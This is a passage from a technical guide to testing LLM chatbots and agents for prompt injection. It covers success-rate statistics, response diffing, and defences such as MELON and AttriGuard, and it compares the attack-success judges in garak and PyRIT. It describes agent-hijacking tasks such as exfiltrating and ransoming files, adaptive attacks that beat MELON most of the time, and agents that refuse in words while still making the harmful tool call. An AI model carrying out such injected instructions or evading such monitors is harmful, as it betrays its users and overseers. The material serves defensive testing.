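If a company tried each reported payload ten times and accepted it if it worked at least five times, a payload with a true success rate of 30% would pass 15% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time. If a researcher ran five batches of ten and submitted only the best one, the 30% payload would get a passing score more than half the time. The company therefore needs to run its own attempts, and an honest report should include the failed attempts.

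### When attempts are not independent

Repeated attacks usually gain less than the formula predicts. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the government standards agency. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the method. The agent worked in simulated settings such as an office or a bank and came across malicious instructions while doing a legitimate job.

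CAISI looked closely at five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to copy the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

If each attack had had an independent 57% chance of working on every attempt, nearly all of them would have worked within 25 attempts. But 57% was an average over attacks with very different success rates. In an extreme case, five of ten attacks always work and five never do, so the success rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after 100. CAISI's results fall between that case and what independent attempts would produce.

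Rewriting the attacks made a larger difference than repeating them. CAISI and its British counterpart developed new attacks for this model and tried them on office tasks reserved for testing. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The rewriting and repetition experiments used different sets of tasks, so the comparison between them is rough.

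AI companies now publish similar figures in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt in a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition described earlier. VentureBeat reports a single-attempt rate of 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. The table compares the results of further attempts with the formula's predictions from those single-attempt rates.

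| Model | Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100 or more. By then, the attacker has succeeded in the easier scenarios, and the remaining ones are much harder than average. Attempts in such benchmarks may also differ in wording, so these figures are not a pure measure of replaying the same text.

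An attack's success rate against a model also depends on the application and its safeguards. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times even without safeguards. A tester therefore can't copy a success rate from a system card into a client's report.

Later models resist these attacks much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 4.8% after 100 attempts, compared with up to 75.6% for Google's Gemini models. According to The Decoder, the rate for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most in resistance to prompt injection. In September 2026, it described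 Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect injection.

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation as before, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 2.3%, provided the scenarios are independent. If many of them are similar, they may provide no more evidence than a few dozen different ones. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

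A tester's own attempts can also fail to be independent, as may have happened when the TicketOracle researchers made all of theirs in one conversation. An application may also store its reply to a common question and reuse it, so that 20 replays amount to one attempt. However, an attacker who studies each reply and rewrites the payload can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

A tester can limit these problems by starting a new conversation for each attempt and spreading the attempts over several hours or days. It also helps to record the time, the model version and, if the client can supply them, the passages the application retrieved. If the attack later stops working, the tester may be able to tell from these records whether the application changed or the attack failed by chance.

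### Retesting after a repair

One replay was enough to confirm that the parameterized query had repaired the shop's category search. Suppose a prompt injection worked 8% of the time and the developer reworded the system prompt to stop it. Even if the new wording made no difference, there would be a 19% chance that 20 replays would all fail.

Bhardwaj built AgentAssay for a related problem, regression testing, which checks whether a change has made a program worse. The tool runs an agent repeatedly and returns a verdict of pass, fail or, if there are too few runs to tell a real change from chance, inconclusive. A security tester could use the same verdicts for a retest by counting each blocked attack as a passing run.

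Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real drop. That figure fits an agent that starts with a pass rate of about 90%. Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take about 210 runs by the same kind of calculation. Bhardwaj puts the price of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

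A sequential test can reduce the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping when it is strong enough. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a payload that works 50% of the time from one that works 10% of the time, with about a 5% risk of either mistake. The tester keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 5, because a success is five times as likely at the higher rate. Each failure multiplies it by 5/9, because the chance of failure is 50% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one. The tester stops when the product goes above 19 or below 1/19. Starting from the first run, two successes in a row are enough to accept the higher rate, and six failures in a row are enough to accept the lower one.

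Bhardwaj reports that this method cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models. The reduction depends on how far apart the two rates are. A tester would still need hundreds of runs to distinguish 50% from 45%. The experiments covered ordinary work, such as customer support, not attacks. Their 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, so the tasks were presumably much simpler than those in the cost estimate.

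Testers don't need statistics to confirm a repair in ordinary code, such as a permission check on the order-lookup function, because one faithful replay of the forbidden tool call is again good evidence of whether the repair works.

### Attackers who can retry

OpenAI gives no reason for choosing 50%, but the threshold has practical advantages. A payload that works half the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, so OpenAI's staff can confirm it quickly. If a payload works 2% of the time, they would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The threshold also discourages reports based on a single odd reply and gives engineers a failure they can reproduce while they work on a fix.

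tianpan.co objects that such a bar excludes most real findings when the target is a model. The post imagines an injection that works 8% of the time against an agent that makes a million tool calls a day, and arrives at 80,000 unauthorized money transfers. This assumes that every call meets the attack. If one call in 10,000 did, there would be eight unauthorized transfers a day, which would still be a serious problem.

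Whether the 50% bar excludes most findings depends on how success rates vary between payloads. Even if only 2% of attacks on a model succeed overall, a few payloads may work nearly every time. The bar would have made little difference in the water bottle experiments by Kaya and colleagues, where most attacks worked either every time or never, though those experiments used older models and selected wordings.

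The case against the 50% bar is strongest when attackers can easily retry. OpenAI's rule concerns text that reaches someone else's agent, so an attacker usually can't resubmit it in the victim's chat. They can still put the same text on many web pages or email it to many people. If it works 5% of the time and reaches 20 agents, there is a 64% chance of at least one victim, and the attacker may not care who that is. Failed attempts may have no consequences for the attacker if the agents ignore the text. But an attacker who wants one particular person's data has a 5% chance if that person's agent reads the email only once.

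Many people can also work on the same target. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants in the Gray Swan competition hijacked all 13 models at least once. Once someone finds a text that works, others can copy it.

The harm an attack does matters as much as how often it succeeds. NIST warns against dismissing an attack that steals a user's files because it succeeds less often than one that sends a harmless email. tianpan.co recommends that companies describe levels of harm in plain language and base payments on them, because CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws, was designed for code, not the behaviour of agents. A company could consider both harm and success rate by estimating how likely an attack is to succeed within the number of attempts a real attacker could make, and what would happen if it did.

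OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they create a direct path to user harm and have a specific fix. It is unclear whether this exception would apply to a hijack that works 8% of the time, because such a hijack belongs to a listed category but falls below the 50% threshold.

A tester working for a client doesn't need to use a bounty program's threshold. If a payload made the shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order in two of 40 fresh conversations, the tester can report that result and a plausible range for the true rate, about 1% to 17%. The shop should fix the missing permission check even if the true rate is 1%.

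## Backslash Powered Scanner: comparing responses

Testers can count successes, as in OpenAI's 50% rule, only if they already know what success looks like. Web testers often start out knowing less and only want to find out whether an input changed the response. James Kettle, PortSwigger's director of research, automated this comparison of responses in 2016 and explained the method in *Backslash Powered Scanning*.

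Most scanners send a fixed list of payloads for known technologies and look for known signs of success. Kettle wanted to find kinds of flaw that nobody had catalogued, so his scanner looks for inputs that make an application behave oddly and then investigates those inputs.

### Pairs of probes

The scanner first sends random letters and digits and records the normal response, which Kettle calls the base response. It then sends a probe, a short input designed to reveal one fact about the application. Suppose the shop's comment form returns its usual page for random text but an error for text with an apostrophe. The application evidently treats apostrophes differently, but this could be harmless, because the programmer may have decided to reject them.

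A second probe distinguishes the two cases by putting a backslash before the apostrophe, which makes the apostrophe ordinary text in many programming languages. A filter that rejects apostrophes would normally reject this probe too. If the usual page comes back instead, the backslash has probably neutralized the apostrophe, so something behind the page is interpreting the visitor's text as code.

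The two probes are nearly identical, so there are few other explanations for a difference between the responses. Kettle built similar pairs for other situations. For example, where the application expects a number, the scanner divides it by zero in one probe and by one in the other. It can also chain pairs to find out which quotation mark surrounds the input, how the language joins text, whether it will run a function, and finally which language it is.

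One of Kettle's published results comes from a site with an SQL injection flaw in the User-Agent header, the request line that identifies the browser. The scanner distinguished the responses by word count.

| Difference between the two probes | Words, first probe | Words, second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Several special characters, unescaped or escaped | 5,357 | 5,263 |
| An apostrophe, unescaped or escaped | 5,357 | 5,263 |
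| Two pieces of text, joined wrongly or correctly | 5,357 | 5,263 |
| A common function, misspelled or spelled correctly | 5,281 | 5,263 |
| A function found only in MySQL, misspelled or spelled correctly | 5,281 | 5,263 |

Every probe that the database could run returned a page of 5,263 words. Broken syntax added 94 words and an unknown function added 18. The last pair identifies the database as MySQL, because any other database would have recognized neither spelling. Kettle considers a false positive extremely unlikely when this many pairs agree.

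### Pages that change by themselves

Web pages can also change between requests. Kettle calls a simple string comparison "utterly useless" on real applications because their responses contain timestamps, one-time tokens and copies of the visitor's input. For example, if a page repeats the search term, any two probes will produce different pages.

About three years earlier, Kettle had tried to solve this with generated patterns. His code compared several responses, kept the text they had in common and put wildcards where they differed. Processing time grew with the square of the page's length, and some patterns were so complex that they halted the scanner. The approach also failed when a page shuffled its content or when part of a timestamp changed only once a minute. If a response didn't match a 500-line pattern, it was hard to work out why. Kettle says these problems delayed the release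 by two years.

The released scanner measures simple attributes of each response and notes which ones stay constant. The attributes include the status code, the content type, the HTML structure, the numbers of lines and words, and how often the input and certain keywords appear. A one-time token changes the text of a page on every visit, but it usually doesn't change the word count.

Kettle also changed how the scanner sends its probes. It sends each pair several times, so a chance difference is less likely to cause a false result. It mixes up the order because some applications alternate between two responses, and if the scanner alternated between two probes, each probe would always get the same response regardless of its content. It uses sets of slightly different probes because some pages use the visitor's input to choose content such as a customer testimonial, and an identical probe would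 always bring up the same one. Finally, a changing value in each request can stop a cache from returning a stored page and making random content look permanent.

The scanner still produced some false alarms when Kettle ran it on a couple of thousand domains. One pair of inputs compared the correct and incorrect spellings of a common function name, and a code search site returned slightly different pages for the two because the correct spelling appears in more programs. Search functions kept causing false alarms like this because they are supposed to respond to what the visitor's words mean.

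### The same assumptions in a chatbot

A chatbot responds to the meaning of nearly every message, so the exception in Kettle's experiment is the norm here. If a tester adds a payload to a question and the reply changes, the model may have followed the payload, refused it or responded with a clarifying question.

The replies may also have no attribute that stays constant. Even with sampling turned off, Thinking Machines got many different texts from identical requests. Word and line counts vary between an ordinary chatbot's replies, so Kettle's scanner would discard them and might have little left to compare except the status code and content type.

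Sets of slightly different probes are also harder to use. Kettle could change the random letters around an apostrophe without changing what the apostrophe did. Changing a few words in a prompt can determine whether an attack works, as Kaya and colleagues found with their water bottle chatbot. A tester therefore needs to know how much replies vary between harmless rewordings before interpreting a difference between two probes.

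The most serious problem is that no character turns a plain-language instruction into data, so a tester can't send an "escaped" version that a model is certain to ignore. Putting the instruction in quotation marks might make the model ignore it on one attempt but not on the next.

The closest published substitute is the rewriting step in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a defence for AI agents. A model rewrites outside text so that it keeps its information but no longer reads as an instruction. For example, a line telling the reader to send a report becomes a remark that the text recommends sending it. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, 12% of attacks still succeeded when the rewriting only turned structured data into sentences, and none succeeded when it also removed the direct address.

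Other parts of the response can still be compared. A status code of 500 indicates a server error, whatever the model wrote. Displaying an image in Quarkslab's chatbot would have changed the page's structure, even if the wording around the image was different each time. Kettle's original probes still suit the ordinary code around the model, including the field names in a JSON request, where CodeWall found Lilli's flaw. There seems to be no published test of how many flaws this kind of scanner finds in chatbots, or how many false alarms it raises.

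### Comparing many replies

If a single reply is a poor basis for comparison, the tester can compare two groups of replies. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) provides a method that amounts to response diffing for free text.

In the shop, the tester might collect 20 replies to a normal question and 20 to the same question with a payload added. Software converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so "Order 1042 shipped on Tuesday" and "Your order left our warehouse on Tuesday" count as similar. The tester then measures how similar the normal replies are to one another and to the replies with the payload. If the payload changed nothing, the two sets of similarity scores should look much the same.

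To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles all 40 replies into two random groups and measures the difference each time. If 4 of 999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, counting the real grouping. The shuffles need no further requests to the model.

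A long wordlist requires more shuffles and more requests. With 500 ineffective payloads and the usual 5% threshold, about 25 would look effective by chance. The simplest correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest, divides the threshold by the number of payloads, giving 0.01%. The tester would then need at least 9,999 shuffles per payload, because 999 shuffles can't produce a probability below 0.1%. Collecting 20 replies for each payload would take 10,000 requests.

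Rauba and colleagues tested the method by asking models a medical question and telling them to answer in a particular role. They expected a role such as doctor or nurse to make little difference and one such as comedian or child to change the answers. GPT-4's answers did not change significantly for any of the four medical roles but did for two of the other four. The answers from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, changed significantly for three medical roles and none of the others. The researchers take this as a sign that smaller models are less robust, but it could also reflect noise, since they had no independent way to check which answers had really changed. They also found changes harder to detect in long prompts, which would be a drawback when testing a chatbot that adds help pages and reviews to every question. They describe the paper as conceptual and call for stronger evidence.

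### Metamorphic testing

Software testers have an older name for this kind of check, metamorphic testing. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any question, only how the answers to related questions should compare. For example, if a customer rewords a question about the return policy, the chatbot should describe the same policy. Kettle's escaped apostrophe also fits, because a properly written comment form should treat it like any other text. In differential testing, a related method, the tester gives the same input to two systems, such as the old and new versions of a chatbot, and looks for disagreements.

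Cho, Ruberto and Terragni reported the largest such study of language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They collected 191 relations from earlier research and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 561,000 comparisons. The tasks included question answering and sentiment analysis. The models violated the expected relation 18% of the time.

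Many of these violations were false alarms. The researchers checked 967 by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. False alarms often arose because the software that reworded the input had changed too much or too little. Tasks with free-form answers produced more false alarms than those with a fixed set of labels. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software failed to recognize two ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

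Cho and colleagues also reran the 99,099 comparisons that had failed, for a total of ten runs each. Of these, 62% failed in at least six runs, and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. A security tester might be less reassured, since the other 38% failed in five runs or fewer.

A comparison also can't reveal a consistent mistake. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake both times. If the shop's chatbot reveals another customer's order however the tester words the question, the replies will be consistent, so the tester also needs a way to judge a single reply.

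A violation also gives little information about its cause, whereas Kettle's pairs identified a particular character and interpreter. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later overview from the same research group, notes that a failed comparison of a model's answers doesn't identify a specific line of code, and that the cause may lie in the model itself. Neither this work nor Rauba and colleagues' method has tested security so far, and how many prompt injections either would find in a deployed chatbot is unknown.

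### Comparing tool calls

The evidence is better for tool calls, which have a function name and a short list of arguments. Most of that evidence comes from defences that run an agent twice and compare what it tries to do.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a hijacked agent's actions depend little on what its user asked for. MELON runs the agent normally, then runs it again with the same retrieved content but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarizing the text. If the shop's chatbot tries to email a stranger in both runs, the instruction probably came from a review and not from the customer. This reverses Kettle's logic, because agreement between the two runs is now the warning sign.

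The researchers tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents for work such as banking and travel booking. They also tested a version that compared the agent's text as well as its tool calls. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with attack success rates for the strongest of four attacks.

| Comparison | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 80% |
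| Text and tool calls together | 17% | 78% |
| Tool calls only | 1% | 68% |

Including the text in the comparison hid many attacks, because the agent made the same malicious call in both runs but wrote different sentences around it. Requiring the calls to match exactly would also be too strict, so MELON compares their meanings with embeddings and, for an email, checks the recipient and ignores the message.

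Comparing only the calls led to more false alarms. MELON stopped the agent in 9% of harmless tasks. In all nine cases, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that these are real security risks, but a tester would still have to explain to the client why the report included a feature that worked as designed.

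The method also can't detect an attack that changes only what the model tells the user. Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% were of this kind, such as attempts to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase. A tester who compared only tool calls would miss a chatbot that gave customers false information about the shop's stock.

AttriGuard's comparison is closer to Kettle's. It keeps the user's request, replaces the outside text with a rewritten version and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. If the call disappears, it probably depended on an instruction in the outside text. None of the ready-made attacks in the main AgentDojo tests succeeded against AttriGuard, although He and colleagues had excluded attacks that act only through text.

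In their experiments with GPT-4.1-mini, AttriGuard completed 71% of harmless tasks when a second model could excuse minor differences in the arguments, but 65% when the calls had to be identical. The researchers still saw some variation between runs after setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seeds where they could. To keep small differences from accumulating, they replay the agent's earlier actions exactly and compare only the next one. A tester can similarly restore the same conversation before each probe.

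Attackers who could study the defence and revise their text did much better against MELON. He and colleagues report that, on 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, such attacks beat MELON 82% of the time and AttriGuard 7% of the time. A tester has an easier job than either defence because they know which review contains the payload and can run the same conversation without it. Neither paper measures how well that works.

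*AgentSentry* (2026) combines the two ideas in four runs, pairing either the original or a neutral request with either the original or a cleaned tool result. This would help a tester separate the effect of a review from the effect of the customer's question. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system instead of the tool calls. Two requests to book the same meeting should leave the same calendar entry, whatever steps the agent took. In the shop, the tester could compare the order database after each run, which would also catch a harmful change that the chatbot didn't mention. Outside testers usually need the client's help for either comparison, because the chat window rarely shows tool calls or the database.

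### Response time

A tester can also compare response times without reading the replies. Response times vary with network conditions and server load, but statistics can account for this noise with enough measurements. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method to test 17 model API providers in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*.

Many of these companies use prompt caching, which saves the model's calculations for a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the model starts its reply sooner. If customers share a cache, a fast response could reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

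The researchers compared two procedures. In the first, one user sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, and then a second user sent a prompt with the same first 95%. In the second, a user sent a new random prompt. They limited replies to one token so the length of the reply couldn't affect the time. They collected 250 timings for each procedure and, like Kettle, shuffled the order.

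They then applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the time limit at which the share of prompts answered differs most between the two sets. If 50% of the new prompts and 80% of the repeated ones got a reply within 200 milliseconds, the gap at that limit would be 30 percentage points. The researchers reported caching only if the probability of getting a gap as large as the one they found by chance was less than 1 in 100 million. With 250 timings in each set, the gap must be about 27 points to meet that threshold.

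Gu and colleagues ran the audit in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight of the 17 companies. At seven, including OpenAI, different customers shared a cache for at least one model. They notified the companies, and at least five made changes. A test that sent 25 preparatory requests before each timing cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

A positive result from this audit is strong evidence of caching, and for two chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic it matched the companies' own documentation. A negative result is much weaker evidence that there is no caching. The researchers found no significant timing difference in DeepSeek's API, even though the API reports when it uses its cache and they confirmed that it was doing so.

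Repeating the measurement can also spoil it, because sending a prompt to check whether it is cached may add it to the cache. The next fast response may then be due to the tester's own request. The researchers could not recover other customers' prompts word by word, partly for this reason and partly because they couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token.

The audit covered direct access to models, where the tester controls almost the whole prompt. In the shop's chatbot, every visitor's request begins with the system prompt. The help page search and the order lookup also add delays. Customers' messages are far shorter than 5,000 tokens, and accuracy in the researchers' tests fell towards chance as prompts became very short.

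## garak and PyRIT: deciding whether an attack succeeded

Comparing responses can show that a payload changed a chatbot's behaviour, but not that the change is a security failure. If there is no crash, database error or other customer's record on the page, somebody has to interpret the reply.

garak is an open-source language model scanner associated with Nvidia, and PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building attacks on AI systems. Both have a separate component that decides whether an attack worked. Reading every reply by hand soon becomes impractical. According to *Understanding detectors*, garak's test prompts often generate tens of thousands of outputs.

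Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled garak on Nmap, a program that discovers the machines on a network by sending them packets and analysing the answers. Each garak "probe" sends prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, and "detectors" score the replies. garak keeps a separate log of the prompts and replies that a detector flagged.

PyRIT's equivalent of a detector is a "scorer". As Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) explain in *PyRIT*, a scorer can be a simple rule, a trained classifier or a language model, and it can return a yes or no, a grade or a category. PyRIT also uses some scorers to guide the attack. Song (2026) notes in *Scoring Scorers* that a "true" score immediately ends a multi-message attack. A false alarm can therefore stop PyRIT before it finds a real flaw.

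### Matching strings

The simplest oracle searches the reply for a piece of text. Song recalls that PyRIT began this way, by looking for a password or the word "Sorry". The password is a good sign of success because a reply is very unlikely to contain it by accident, but "Sorry" is a poor sign of refusal because chatbots apologize for many reasons.

If there is no secret to look for, the tester can tell the model to include an unusual phrase in its reply and then check for that phrase. PortSwigger's AI Prompt Fuzzer uses such phrases and lets the tester set how many times one must appear before the attack counts as successful. This helps when an application repeats the user's message, including the phrase, above the answer. But a model that prints a harmless phrase on request might still refuse to reveal a customer's order.

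garak's MitigationBypass detector searches for refusals instead. According to garak's documentation, it has a list of phrases from ChatGPT's refusals and counts any reply without one as a hit. Suppose a tester asks the shop's chatbot about someone else's order. The reply "Only the account holder can see that" is a refusal, but a detector without that phrase on its list would report a success. If the list includes "sorry", the reply "Sorry for the wait! That order went to 12 Mill Lane" would pass as a refusal, although the chatbot has just disclosed an address.

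Researchers have found both kinds of error in practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that refusal matching wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless replies in a set of 100 prompt-reply pairs. Three experts had labelled the pairs, about half of which were successful jailbreaks. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that treated the word "unethical" as a refusal when the model was promising to produce unethical content. Another detector missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

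Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT and two other scanners against four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37% in its worst category. PyRIT's model-based scorers were the most reliable overall, although one of its test sets had only 20 prompts. The results are for versions from 2024, and both garak and PyRIT have changed a great deal since.

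Derczynski and colleagues had already acknowledged that string detectors find only known problems. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* now describes testing the detectors against replies labelled by people and language models. It cautions that a string detector's low score may only mean that it was not designed to recognize some replies. That is a fair defence of the code, but the tester still gets wrong results for those replies. garak has also added a refusal classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples.

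String matching suits output that another program will parse. Microsoft's *True/False Scorers* lists fast checks for scripts, database commands and image links in a model's reply. These checks don't need a second model to judge the reply, and they always give the same result for the same text. A match shows only that the model wrote the script, so the tester still has to check whether it runs, as Quarkslab's script did.

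### Invented successes

Some false successes are convincing even to a careful human reader. Selvi warns that a model asked for its previous instructions may invent a list of them. It may also invent details about something the attacker mentioned that doesn't exist. For example, if a tester asks the shop's chatbot about its "staff mode", the chatbot may describe the mode's features even though no such mode exists.

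Selvi therefore recommends giving testers the real prompt so they can check a supposed leak against it line by line. If the reply reproduces an odd rule about refunds on garden furniture, the leak is real, but the model may have guessed if the reply says only that the assistant should be polite and discuss the shop. Without the prompt, a tester has to ask the vendor for confirmation, as HouYi's researchers did with Writesonic.

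A chatbot can invent private data, such as a customer, an order number and an address, as easily as it can invent a system prompt. The client can check whether the data is real by looking up the order in the database.

### Model judges

A model judge receives the reply, usually along with the original request and some written criteria, and returns a verdict. The verdict depends heavily on the criteria. garak's documentation describes one judge that checks whether the model refused and another that checks whether the reply contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal. A reply that says "Sure" but provides nothing useful would count as a successful attack under the first judge but not the second.

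A judge can recognize successes that a string search would miss. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. In one exchange, the chatbot spelled out the password with a space after each letter. A search for the whole word would have found nothing, but PyRIT's judge recognized it.

Song reports that PyRIT's judges wrongly flagged off-topic replies and harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content surrounded by disclaimers and polite words. To measure these errors, Microsoft's testers and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred replies. The table shows results from Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* for two kinds of judge, both using GPT-4o. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge flags.

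| What counts as a success | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply that is not a refusal | 76% | 96% | 83% |
| A reply that achieves the attacker's goal | 89% | 70% | 81% |

The two judges have almost the same accuracy, but a tester would have very different work with each because the first produces more false alarms and the second misses 30% of successful attacks. Another version of the second judge, with the same model and temperature, found only 55% of them, presumably because its instructions were different. PyRIT therefore stores separate results for each combination of model, instructions and settings.

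Studies seem to disagree sharply about how good model judges are. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts each labelled 700 replies drawn at random from 32,491. They agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. Three model judges agreed with them 88.5% to 97.1% of the time, so by this measure a model judge is about as good as a second expert.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do only slightly better than chance. The study collected human labels for 6,642 replies that four open-weight models had given to direct requests and several kinds of attack. On 2,746 of these replies, half harmful and half harmless, four judges averaged below 60% accuracy. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict did not fix this, and the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

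The difference probably comes largely from how the researchers chose the replies. In the coin-flip study, people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This saved them from reading thousands of obvious refusals, but it removed the easiest cases. A judge could do badly on the remaining replies and still agree with experts on more than 90% of all replies. The four judges were also older, specialized models, so the result may not apply to current general-purpose ones.

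A judge can sort a large number of replies quite well because most are easy to classify. Running a second judge on the replies the first one marked as successful attacks may add little, since judges tend to make the same mistakes on those replies.

### Checking actions

When an application can use tools, the tester can examine the application's actions instead of its text. Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ASEval*, point out that an agent may refuse a request in words while still carrying it out through a tool call. It may also give an innocent final reply after sending private data to an attacker several messages earlier. An oracle that checks only the final reply would miss both failures.

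Their tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and browse the web on its user's computer. The researchers ran 1,512 attack cases on agents built around 11 models, three times each, in isolated containers. They recorded every message, tool call and result. The oracle counted an attack as successful only if this record contained evidence that the agent had taken the harmful action.

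The oracle is still a model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, but it reads a log of actions and applies specific criteria for each kind of harm. The researchers checked it against human labels for 200 runs. It wrongly reported five successes and missed two, giving a precision of 90.6% and a recall of 96.0%. These figures are better than PyRIT's published ones, although the two tests used different material.

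Some cases call for judgement even with a complete log. If a user vaguely asks the agent to clean up a folder and it deletes everything, the log shows the deletion but not whether the user wanted it. When the forbidden result is precisely defined, such as a changed email address in the shop's database, ordinary code can check for it without a judge, just as a server log can confirm a callback.

An action check can also miss harm that it wasn't written to detect. Ma and colleagues therefore gave each run a general security score from 1 to 5. Among the attacks that never achieved their intended harm in three runs, 14% still scored below 4 because the agent did something else unsafe. Like comparisons of tool calls, action checks miss harm that consists only of words, and outside testers usually need the client's help to use them.

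### Fifty-nine flagged replies

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when successful attacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 replies are real successes, a judge that is right 95% of the time on successes and failures alike will, on average, flag about 10 real successes and 50 failures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Failures | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
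| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The judge flags about 59 replies, made up of 9 or 10 of the 10 successful attacks (95%) and about 50 of the 990 failed ones (5%). About five out of six flagged replies are therefore false alarms.

Published precision figures can hide this problem because a judge's precision falls when successes are rarer. Microsoft's figures imply that nearly half of the replies in its labelled set were real successes. The next table applies the measured error rates to the same 1,000 replies, using false alarm rates derived from the published figures.

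| Judge | Successes found | Failures wrongly flagged | Replies flagged | Real successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, any reply that is not a refusal | 96% | 28.4% | 291 | 10 |
| PyRIT, attacker's goal achieved | 70% | 8.3% | 90 | 7 |
| ASEval | 96% | 3.3% | 43 | 10 |

These are rough estimates, particularly for ASEval, where the rate of false alarms rests on five mistakes. The coin-flip study provides some direct evidence that the problem is real. Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, people judged only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

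A tester should therefore treat a flagged reply as a lead, as web testers already do with outliers in Intruder's table. If each reply takes two minutes to check, the 59 flagged replies take about two hours and all 1,000 would take 33 hours, so the judge saves most of the work even though most of its alarms are false. Rereading a reply isn't always enough, because the model may have invented the apparent success. To rule that out, the tester has to check the reply against the real prompt, the database or a log.

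Manually confirming flagged replies does not find the successes that the judge missed. With the second PyRIT judge, three real successes would remain among about 910 unflagged replies, and a tester who read 100 of those replies at random would have less than a one in three chance of finding any of the three. Testing the judge beforehand on known successes is more efficient, and PyRIT's and garak's labelled sets make this possible.

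### Comparing success rates

False alarms also distort the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the rate that a judge will report on average:

`reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)`

Here, a is the true success rate, t is the share of successes that the judge flags, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In the example with 1,000 replies, the true rate is 1%, but the rate measured by the judge is 5.9%. If the developer fixed the flaw completely, the measured rate would fall only to 5%, so the repair would look almost useless.

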